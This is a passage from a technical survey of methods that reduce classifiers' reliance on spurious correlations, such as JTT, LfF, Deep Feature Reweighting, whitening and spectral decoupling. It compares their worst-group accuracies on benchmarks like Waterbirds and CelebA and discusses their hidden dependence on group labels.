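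With 99.5% of the training images fitting the correlation, LfF raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35.3% to 63.4%, ahead of the 59.7% that Group DRO reached with group labels. On CIFAR-10 photographs whose type of corruption usually matched the object, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 31.7%. Deliberately biasing the first network was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy on the 99% version of Colored MNIST, the second network scored 49.9%, no better than ERM, compared with 74.0% for the full method. An ordinary network also learns something about the digits, which makes its mistakes less informative.

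### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, drops the special loss and the simultaneous training:

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ passes through the data.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a new network on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

The second network therefore minimises

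$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Training of the first network has to stop early because a network that fits every training image leaves $E$ empty. Liu and colleagues used $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, and $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA.

They also used the hidden group labels to see which Waterbirds images the first network had misclassified. Their figures imply an error set of about 257 images, with roughly the composition shown below. The last two columns give each group's share of the total weight, which equals its share of the loss if every image has the same loss.

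| Group | Training images | In error set | Share under ERM | Share under JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 72.9% | 13% |

For example, the waterbirds on land count as 49 × 100 + 7 = 4,907 images out of a total of about 30,300. The two minority groups' combined share of the weight rises from 5% to 39%.

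However, more than half of JTT's error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. These images still help, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the mix of groups, rather than by finding particularly instructive images, and part of that change is ordinary class balancing.

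On CivilComments, the benefit of upweighting the model's errors may come almost entirely from class balancing. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments were nearly absent from the error set. Liu and colleagues note that just balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset.

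These are the worst-group test accuracies they report, in percent, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. It loses some average accuracy in exchange, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

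Keeping the error set fixed also matters. An older method, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50 passes. They don't have a full explanation, but one likely reason is that minority images leave the set as soon as the network has learned them, so they lose their extra weight and the network can go back to relying on the background.

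### Tuning brings the group labels back

JTT and LfF train without group labels, but the results above come from settings chosen using those labels. Liu and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reprints their results next to those for its own method, DivDis, which trains several classifiers to disagree on unlabeled target data. Accuracies are for the worst group on the test set, in percent, and drops are in percentage points.

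| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Drop | CelebA, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 24.2 | 81.1 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 33.9 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 13.9 | 64.4 | 36.1 | 28.3 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 4.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |

When tuned by average accuracy, JTT does about as well as ERM did with standard settings (60.0% and 41.1%), and LfF does much worse. DivDis is far less sensitive to the tuning criterion, although it starts from a much lower accuracy on CelebA.

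Upweighting the minority lowers average accuracy, so tuning for average accuracy tends to undo the upweighting. In JTT, setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes it entirely and leaves ERM. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning by average accuracy typically selected weaker weight penalties and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

JTT needs few labels, though knowing which attribute to label is still harder than collecting them. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%, probably because a sample that small would contain only about seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough.

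Later papers often acknowledge this dependence. *NeuronTune* (2025) classifies methods that infer groups from errors as semi-supervised because they need some held-out group labels to perform best. In their own comparison, Park and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to select the final model for every method, including those designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the methods would perform for a user without group labels.

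### When the mistakes mark the wrong examples

These methods cannot distinguish mislabelled images from minority images. A first network that relies on the background will misclassify most mislabelled images from the majority groups, and JTT then gives them the same hundredfold weight as real minority images.

Experiments show that wrong labels can seriously harm methods that rely on a model's mistakes. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) gave random labels to 1% of the images in a version of Colored MNIST, a normal error rate for real datasets. LfF's training collapsed after a few iterations and never recovered, while the other methods tested tolerated the noise. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) found that, as the share of wrong labels grew, every debiasing method it compared did worse than ordinary training, except one that scores examples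 by entropy. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that a standard loss correction for noisy labels doesn't help two-stage methods.

Correctly labelled images can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trained networks on only the hardest 10% of images, those for which an early network's predictions were furthest from the labels. On Waterbirds, this gave 88.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% from training on all the data with balanced classes. But it did worse than training on all the data on MetaShift, which consists of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors (35.2% compared with 73.2%), and on a version of UrbanCars with only the background as a spurious feature (28.5% compared with 66.0%). Good results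 on Waterbirds can therefore be misleading, because the two kinds of difficulty happen to overlap in that dataset.

When the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, the training set has no minority images. The first network's remaining mistakes are hard or mislabelled images, and upweighting them does not steer the second network towards the core feature. In the DivDis experiments, JTT did no better than guessing on MNIST-CIFAR with a complete correlation. Nam and colleagues state that LfF assumes some conflicting examples exist.

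One of their results looks like an exception. They collected photographs of six actions. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it elsewhere. LfF still raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, which they attribute to the extra weight it puts on relatively hard training images. The place cue may be weaker in those images, so the training set can still contain useful variation even if no image contradicts the cue.

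### Attempts to remove the remaining labels

*Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, from June 2026, tries to separate images that conflict with the spurious feature from images that are hard to recognise. It first trains a spurious network for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass, it reweights every example by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\text{its loss}}{\text{median loss}}\right),$$

so that the easiest examples count most. It then freezes this network and trains a core network, adding the logarithm of the spurious network's probabilities to the core network's outputs. If the spurious network gives a waterbird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird, the core network starts ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 units behind and has to find other evidence to make up the difference. An image that the spurious network already gets right provides little to learn.

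Each image is scored by its average loss over training, once for each network. To select 10% of the data, the method sorts the images into two clusters by the spurious network's loss and takes the high-loss cluster first. It fills the remaining places with images from the low-loss cluster that cover the full range of difficulty for the core network. It then discards both networks and trains a new one by ERM, with balanced classes, on the selected images.

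Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds, from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift, and from 56.6% to 83.4% on Colored MNIST. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Replacing the inferred clusters with the true groups added only 0.2 points on Waterbirds but 4.9 on Colored MNIST, so the clustering is good but imperfect. Mislabelled images would presumably also end up in the high-loss cluster, which the method selects first.

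The paper avoids model selection by copying its training settings from earlier studies, with no tuning and no early stopping. This improves on JTT but still relies indirectly on group labels, because the learning rate and weight penalty for Waterbirds are one of three pairs that Liu and colleagues compared by worst-group accuracy. The share of data to keep also matters. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9% with 10% of the data, 88.6% with 40% and 83.5% with 60%, but on MetaShift, 40% was better than 10%. A user without group labels has no obvious way to find the best share.

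*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains differently but still uses group labels to select models. After a short period of ERM, it averages the feature vectors of each class into a prototype. It then measures how much closer each image is to its own class's prototype than to the other class's, and splits the training set in half at the median. Further training penalises differences between the halves in their loss and in the rescaling of the classifier's outputs that would fit each half best.

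Images in which the bird doesn't match the background should fall in the low-scoring half, and on Waterbirds nearly all of them seem to. But because they make up only 5% of the training set, they can make up at most about 10% of that half. ProME therefore gets a much weaker signal than a method that uses group labels.

ProME compensates in a second stage, which uses a validation set with group labels. It refits the final layer of each saved version of the network on this set, giving the groups equal weight, and then keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same set. ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above the next best method's with the same access to labels, although Wang and colleagues took the competing figures from papers with different protocols.

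The final result seems to depend mostly on the second stage, at least on Waterbirds. Four variants of the first stage scored from 69.0% to 81.2% before the refit and from 90.3% to 91.6% after it. Splitting the data by loss instead of by distance to the prototypes worked slightly better, and removing the penalty made no clear difference to the final result. These experiments give little evidence that a cleverer way of inferring groups makes much difference once group labels are available for the refit.

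The strongest sign that inferred groups can replace real ones is the performance of XRM, an earlier method that infers groups automatically and passes them to Group DRO. In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues list XRM as using no group labels, even for validation. Its worst-group accuracy averages 83.1% over the three datasets, compared with 83.4% for Group DRO with real labels. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) builds balanced groups without human annotation, using spurious cues it discovers automatically.

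Inferred groups are less reliable for choosing between trained models. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that group accuracy on the validation set often predicted test accuracy poorly, and that inaccurate inferred labels made the problem worse. In one experiment, selection by the inferred labels picked a worse model even though another candidate was about as good as the model chosen with the true labels.

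## Is retraining only the last layer enough?

Most of ProME's gain on Waterbirds came from refitting the final layer, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the same kind of refit removes nearly all of Group DRO's advantage over ERM. Both results suggest that a network trained in the standard way represents the bird well enough, but its final layer gives that information too little weight. Retraining this layer takes little compute, and with pretrained networks it works about as well as Group DRO on the usual benchmarks. It can't help if the network never learned the core feature, and it may leave some reliance on the shortcut if a single learned feature responds to both the core cue and the shortcut.

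### Deep Feature Reweighting

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, of which a ResNet-50 has 2,048. The last layer then scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only the second part. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

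1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. From a held-out set with group labels, take every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Compute the features $z_i$ of these examples and rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
5. Fit a new linear classifier $w$ by logistic regression with an L1 penalty:

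$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w\cdot z_i, y_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. This matters because there are few images to train on. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced draw has 4 × 133 = 532 images for 2,048 features, and many different sets of weights would fit them perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

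These are the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments is the version with 16 overlapping groups.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

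DFR roughly matches Group DRO without group labels on the training set, but it fits weights to the validation labels, which JTT and Group DRO use only to choose settings. It also depends much less on how the first network was trained. One ERM network with an unlucky choice of settings scored 24.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and refitting its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

The refit works best on examples that the network hasn't seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced subset of the training set instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has already fitted those examples, so their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. To check this, they removed the minority groups from the ERM stage and used them only in the refit. Accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, even though the feature extractor had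 learned from less varied data. If minority examples are scarce, it can be better to use them only to refit the last layer.

Retraining more of the network did not help. Retraining the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as retraining the last layer alone in that experiment. Training all the layers from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6%.

### Evidence that the network had already learned the bird

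For DFR to work this well, the features must contain more than the background. To check this more directly, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
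| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was never trained on birds against the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Images that included a background could still mislead it. A network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A linear correction should work in this situation, because changing the weight of one part has little effect on the other.

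The bias also appeared when the task was to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. The network trained on images in which bird and background always matched scored 36.1% on the worst group of ordinary images but 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

All these networks started from ImageNet weights, however, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. When training started from random weights, ERM scored 6.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and DFR raised this only to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR still reached 85.0% from random weights. A good feature extractor seems to need either pretraining or a training set much larger than Waterbirds.

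### How much the starting network matters

The starting network affected accuracy after refitting more than group-robust training did. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 models by ERM across Waterbirds, CelebA, the satellite dataset FMOW and a set of chest X-rays, then refitted the last layer of each. On the first three datasets, a model's average accuracy before refitting predicted its worst-group accuracy afterwards almost linearly. On the X-rays, refitting rarely improved the models, possibly because their last layers already weighted the features well.

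The best result on Waterbirds came from ConvNeXt Large, a more modern image network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet. It scored 88.9% on the worst group after ERM and 97.2% after the refit. A similar model reached 92.2% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is less impressive because ImageNet-22k includes many of the same bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues got 94% from a version of this model without training its features on Waterbirds.

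Their 50.6% on FMOW, against a previous best of 47.6%, is also partly due to the dates of the validation images used in the refit. Like the test images, these come from later years than the training images, so the new last layer could adapt to the later period as well as to the worst region.

Regularisation mainly affected the last layer. On CelebA, training without a weight penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit, by about five points, and the highest after it. Some kinds of data augmentation did change the features, sometimes for the worse. Random erasing, which blanks out a block of each training image, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds after the refit. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the block often hides the whole bird but rarely the whole background, so the network learns to rely more on the background.

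### Refitting with fewer group labels

DFR needs group labels to build its balanced set. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, infers the balance from the network's errors, much as JTT does. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example the weight

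$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i).$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first network gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y}$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favour errors. With $\gamma = 4.4$, a waterbird whose correct label gets a probability of 5% counts about 63 times as much as one whose correct label gets 99%. At this setting, the two minority groups of Waterbirds make up 5% of the training images but get 46% of the total weight. AFR also penalises the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, which keeps the refit from losing accuracy on the majority groups or overfitting to a small set.

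Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't need to stop training its first network early, because it looks for errors on examples the network hasn't trained on, where the network still does worse on minority groups. It can therefore start from any network trained in the ordinary way, and the refit takes less than a minute once the features are stored. Qiu and colleagues report the best results at the time on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels.

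In their 2023 paper on refitting with fewer annotations, LaBonte and colleagues instead compare two models on held-out data and refit the last layer on examples where the predictions differ. If one model relies on the background more than the other, the predictions should differ mostly on images where the background and the bird conflict. The selected examples would then include a larger share of minority examples than the held-out data as a whole. This method, called SELF, needs class labels for the selected examples but no group labels.

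Like JTT, Qiu and colleagues' method uses group labels for tuning. They choose $\gamma$ and the penalty by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to fit the last layer, not just for tuning.

### Why refitting works

More surprisingly, LaBonte and colleagues also reported that refitting on held-out data seemed to help even when those data had the same group imbalance as the training set, which they described as a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later concluded, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, that most of the gain came from better group balance in the held-out data.

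Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, which was based on neural collapse, a phenomenon in which the features of all the training examples in a class converge to the class average. They proposed that the majority group would dominate that average and bias the last layer. Held-out features would not collapse in this way, so refitting on them might lead to a fairer boundary, the one with the largest margin. But the training features had not collapsed even after three times the usual amount of training, and the refitted classifier was still far from the largest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin on the held-out set was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

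They then varied the ratio of minority-group to majority-group examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples. Refitting generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did worse when it was less balanced. The best ratio varied, since accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. On all four standard benchmarks, refitting on equally imbalanced data without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference.

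This accounts for most of the earlier gains. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, their ERM baseline used class oversampling, which can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained, so refitting had a lot of lost accuracy to recover. AFR's weights balance the groups indirectly, and with $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary class balancing.

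The refit can still recover lost accuracy in some cases. Hill and colleagues found that refitting with balanced classes could bring a network up to the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM model, even if the network's first stage had gone badly. Someone with a trained network and a small held-out set can therefore repair the network without retraining all of it.

Data can also be balanced either by weighting examples or by discarding some of them (subsampling). The corrected weights that Stromberg and colleagues derived can perform clearly better than subsampling. With 20% of the examples in the rare class, five examples per feature, and each class centre two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% for both classes with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling.

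DFR nevertheless discards data, and on CelebA this seems to be the right choice. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted on the validation set by drawing equally from each group without discarding any examples, worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR, although that version also lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging. A possible reason is that, in the theorem, no weight can balance the errors once the number of features per example exceeds twice the rare group's share of the data. The CelebA validation set is well above that limit, with 2,048 features for about 19,900 images, or 0.10 features per image, while blond men make up less than 1% of the images. The theorem concerns two classes and idealised data, so applying it to four groups is only an analogy.

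### Whitening the features

A linear classifier has a simplicity bias of its own. If one feature varies five times as much as another, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. An L2 penalty charges for the square of the weight, so using the louder feature costs 1/25 as much. More generally, let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The penalty is then proportional to

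$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

which favours the directions with the most variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, remove this preference by whitening the features before the fit. Whitening rotates the features into uncorrelated directions and scales each to the same variance. DFR's rescaling in step 4 is weaker because it leaves correlations between features in place, and several correlated features can still add up to one loud direction.

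Whitening provably has the intended effect in a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. If the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and both features have little noise, the spurious feature's influence on the score approaches about 2% of the core feature's, regardless of the spurious feature's magnitude.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier by 13.5 points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over rescaling each feature separately. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method needs neither group labels nor knowledge of the shortcut, but it relies on the shortcut lying in the high-variance directions. Negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, may not lie in those directions, which could explain the result there.

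Whitening helps less when added to methods that already balance the groups. It brought a significant gain to DFR or AFR only on Waterbirds. It lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points when combined with NeuronTune, which removes features that are strongly active on misclassified examples. Holstege and colleagues found that on the other datasets these methods had already moved the classifier away from the high-variance directions.

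### Features that respond to both cues

Refitting the last layer can change how much weight a feature gets, but it can't separate the core and spurious cues within a feature that mixes them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such features in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To get a balanced set for DFR, they pasted patches onto some of the malignant images in the validation and test sets.

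| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

These accuracies are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they appear. A pasted patch did not make the ERM network more likely to miss a malignant lesion (65.0% against 64.4%), so most of its errors probably came from the rarity of malignant images, which make up 12% of the training set. DFR corrected for that rarity but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. DFR may also have learned a new shortcut, because every pasted patch in the refitting data was on a malignant image. If pasted patches look different from real ones, the network could use them to predict the label.

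The stronger evidence comes from maps of where individual features respond in an image. Some features responded only to the patch, and DFR gave them zero weight. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but switched to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. A linear classifier can't easily correct such a feature, because it represents different things in different images. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset aren't conclusive. Still, good worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

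### Is the feature missing or only unused?

The refit in DFR is a form of linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to a frozen network's features to test what information they contain. If a network fails on images where the cues conflict but a probe on its features succeeds, the network has learned the core feature and isn't using it. If the probe fails too, the core feature may be missing. The probe must be fitted to data in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label, or it could succeed by using the same shortcut.

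Deleting the shortcut from the image is less reliable. If a black rectangle replaces the digit in MNIST-CIFAR, for example, the network may still ignore the photograph. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat the empty space as a 1.

Kirichenko and colleagues used probes to re-examine Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. They also tested two easier versions, one with a handwritten 7 or 9 in the lower half of the image and the other with a coat or dress. The networks started from random weights, so pretraining could not have supplied the core feature. When the upper digit always matched the label, all three networks scored 0% on the worst group. Probes still recovered the lower digit and the clothing with high accuracy.

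But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned the feature from the task. The control was a network trained only on the upper digits, without the lower halves of the images. A probe fitted to its features for the complete images still reached 92.5% for the lower digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for the photographs. Edge detectors learned from one kind of image are presumably useful for another.

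Only the probe for the lower digits, at 99%, did enough better than this control to be good evidence of learning. The probe for clothing did about as well as the control, so it doesn't show that the network had learned anything specific to coats and dresses. The probe for the photographs, the hardest case, was also no better than the control, which was itself not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The core feature therefore seems to be missing in that case, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect.

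A linear probe might miss a feature because the network encodes it in a form that no linear classifier can read. A probe can also fail because it has too few examples, as the five-point loss from dropping DFR's L1 penalty shows.

Some features are only partly learned. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which colour and class were completely correlated, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, while a network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. ImageNet networks also learn shape only partly. In pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

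Retraining only the last layer can be enough if the original training data includes a few counterexamples. When 1% of the MNIST-CIFAR training images paired the digit with the wrong photograph, a probe recovered the photograph's class almost as accurately as a network trained on photographs alone. Without counterexamples, the digit was enough to classify every training image, so the feature extractor learned little that would help the last layer tell cars from trucks, even when that layer was refitted on perfectly balanced data.

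## Can a single network be made to learn more than the simplest feature?

Refitting the last layer can't help if the feature extractor has barely learned the core feature, as with the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. Several methods therefore change how the whole network trains, so that it keeps learning after it has fitted the labels with the easiest feature. These methods train without group labels or target data, and most beat ERM in at least one test. But some work only if the training data contain counterexamples, and one needs a validation set to determine which feature the network keeps.

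### Limiting the network's confidence

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an example's margin $m$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{m})$, which falls from 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability ($m = 0$) to 0.00005 at $m = 10$. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the imbalance between features to this shrinking gradient.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on the network's raw scores, or logits. If $\hat y_i$ is the logit for example $i$ and the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, the loss is

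$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2.$$

The margin is $m = y_i\hat y_i$, so the penalty pulls it towards zero with strength $\lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two forces balance at a margin of about 1.6, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 84%. Training raises smaller margins and lowers larger ones, so the loss is lowest when every example has that margin. An easy feature that fits some examples much better than others can't achieve this alone, so learning other features that even out the margins still reduces the loss. In a simplified model of a very wide network, Pezeshki and colleagues show that the pull from each example settles at a level that depends only on $\lambda$, however strong the competing features are.

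The penalty can work even when the easy feature classifies every example correctly. In their toy example, one coordinate separated two crescent-shaped classes by a narrow gap, and ordinary training used only that coordinate. With the penalty, the network learned a curved boundary that used both. But if the easy feature can give every example the same large margin, as a clean digit might in MNIST-CIFAR, there are no uneven margins for the penalty to correct. The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes the method as requiring data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

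The main demonstration uses a two-class version of Colored MNIST. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in about 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. ERM scored 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour, and on test images with colour but no digit it scored 9.4%, the same as ERM. But it was much less confident in those answers, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

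Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test distribution and caution that this isn't possible in general. On CelebA, they report that worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This result comes from a variant that penalises the distance between each logit and a target value. Each class has its own target and penalty strength, which makes four settings to tune. Separate targets can also compensate for the rarity of blond hair, which causes much of the error on CelebA, so it is unclear how much less the network relied on gender. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) also used the four-setting variant and took the settings for that experiment directly from the test split.

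### Erasing what an early layer can read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the assumption that simple features appear in a network's early layers and then crowd out complex ones in later layers. Their method attaches a small auxiliary classifier partway up the network and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the main network as usual, and train the auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the features at its layer. The auxiliary classifier's gradients don't reach the main network, so it can only read features that are already there.
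2. After a set number of batches, freeze the auxiliary classifier and change the layers below it so that its predictions become uninformative.

For $n$ classes, the second step minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to class $c$. This is lowest when every class gets the same probability. A deeper or higher auxiliary classifier can read more complex features, so its size and position determine what the sieve removes.

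Tiwari and Shenoy choose these settings by validation accuracy, so which feature the network ends up using depends on the validation set. They tested this on data where both features predict the label perfectly, using validation images in which one of the two was random. With colour as the simple feature and the digit as the complex one, accuracy on images with random colours rose from 57.0% under ERM to 99.5%. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy with random digits rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%.

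The sieve did stop the network from relying on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR. When the photographs were random and the digits intact, accuracy was 48.9%, about chance, compared with 100% under ERM. But the network learned little about the photographs, even though networks trained only on them can exceed 95% accuracy. Suppressing an easy feature evidently doesn't guarantee that the network learns the hard one.

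The results on real photographs are better. One test used Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of six actions from Nam and colleagues, in which no training image contradicts the link between action and place. The sieve reached 65.8% when its settings were chosen on images from the training distribution, and 72.1% when they were chosen on a fifth of the test images. The ERM baseline for the first case is 35.3%, but comparing the two exaggerates the sieve's effect, because the sieve started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, had already reached 60.9%.

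Pretraining also makes the largest claimed gain harder to interpret. Tiwari and Shenoy trained on ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, and tested on ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that ImageNet models misclassify. Their method reached 40.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.9% for ERM and 36.0% for the best earlier method. But the pretrained network had probably already learned from many of the ImageNet-9 images, with finer labels.

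### Making the output use every feature

Even if a network has learned the core feature, the spurious one can have more influence on its predictions if more of its hidden features track the spurious one. Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined the 32 features in the last hidden layer of a small network trained on coloured digits. Of these, 26 closely tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape, although shape was the better predictor.

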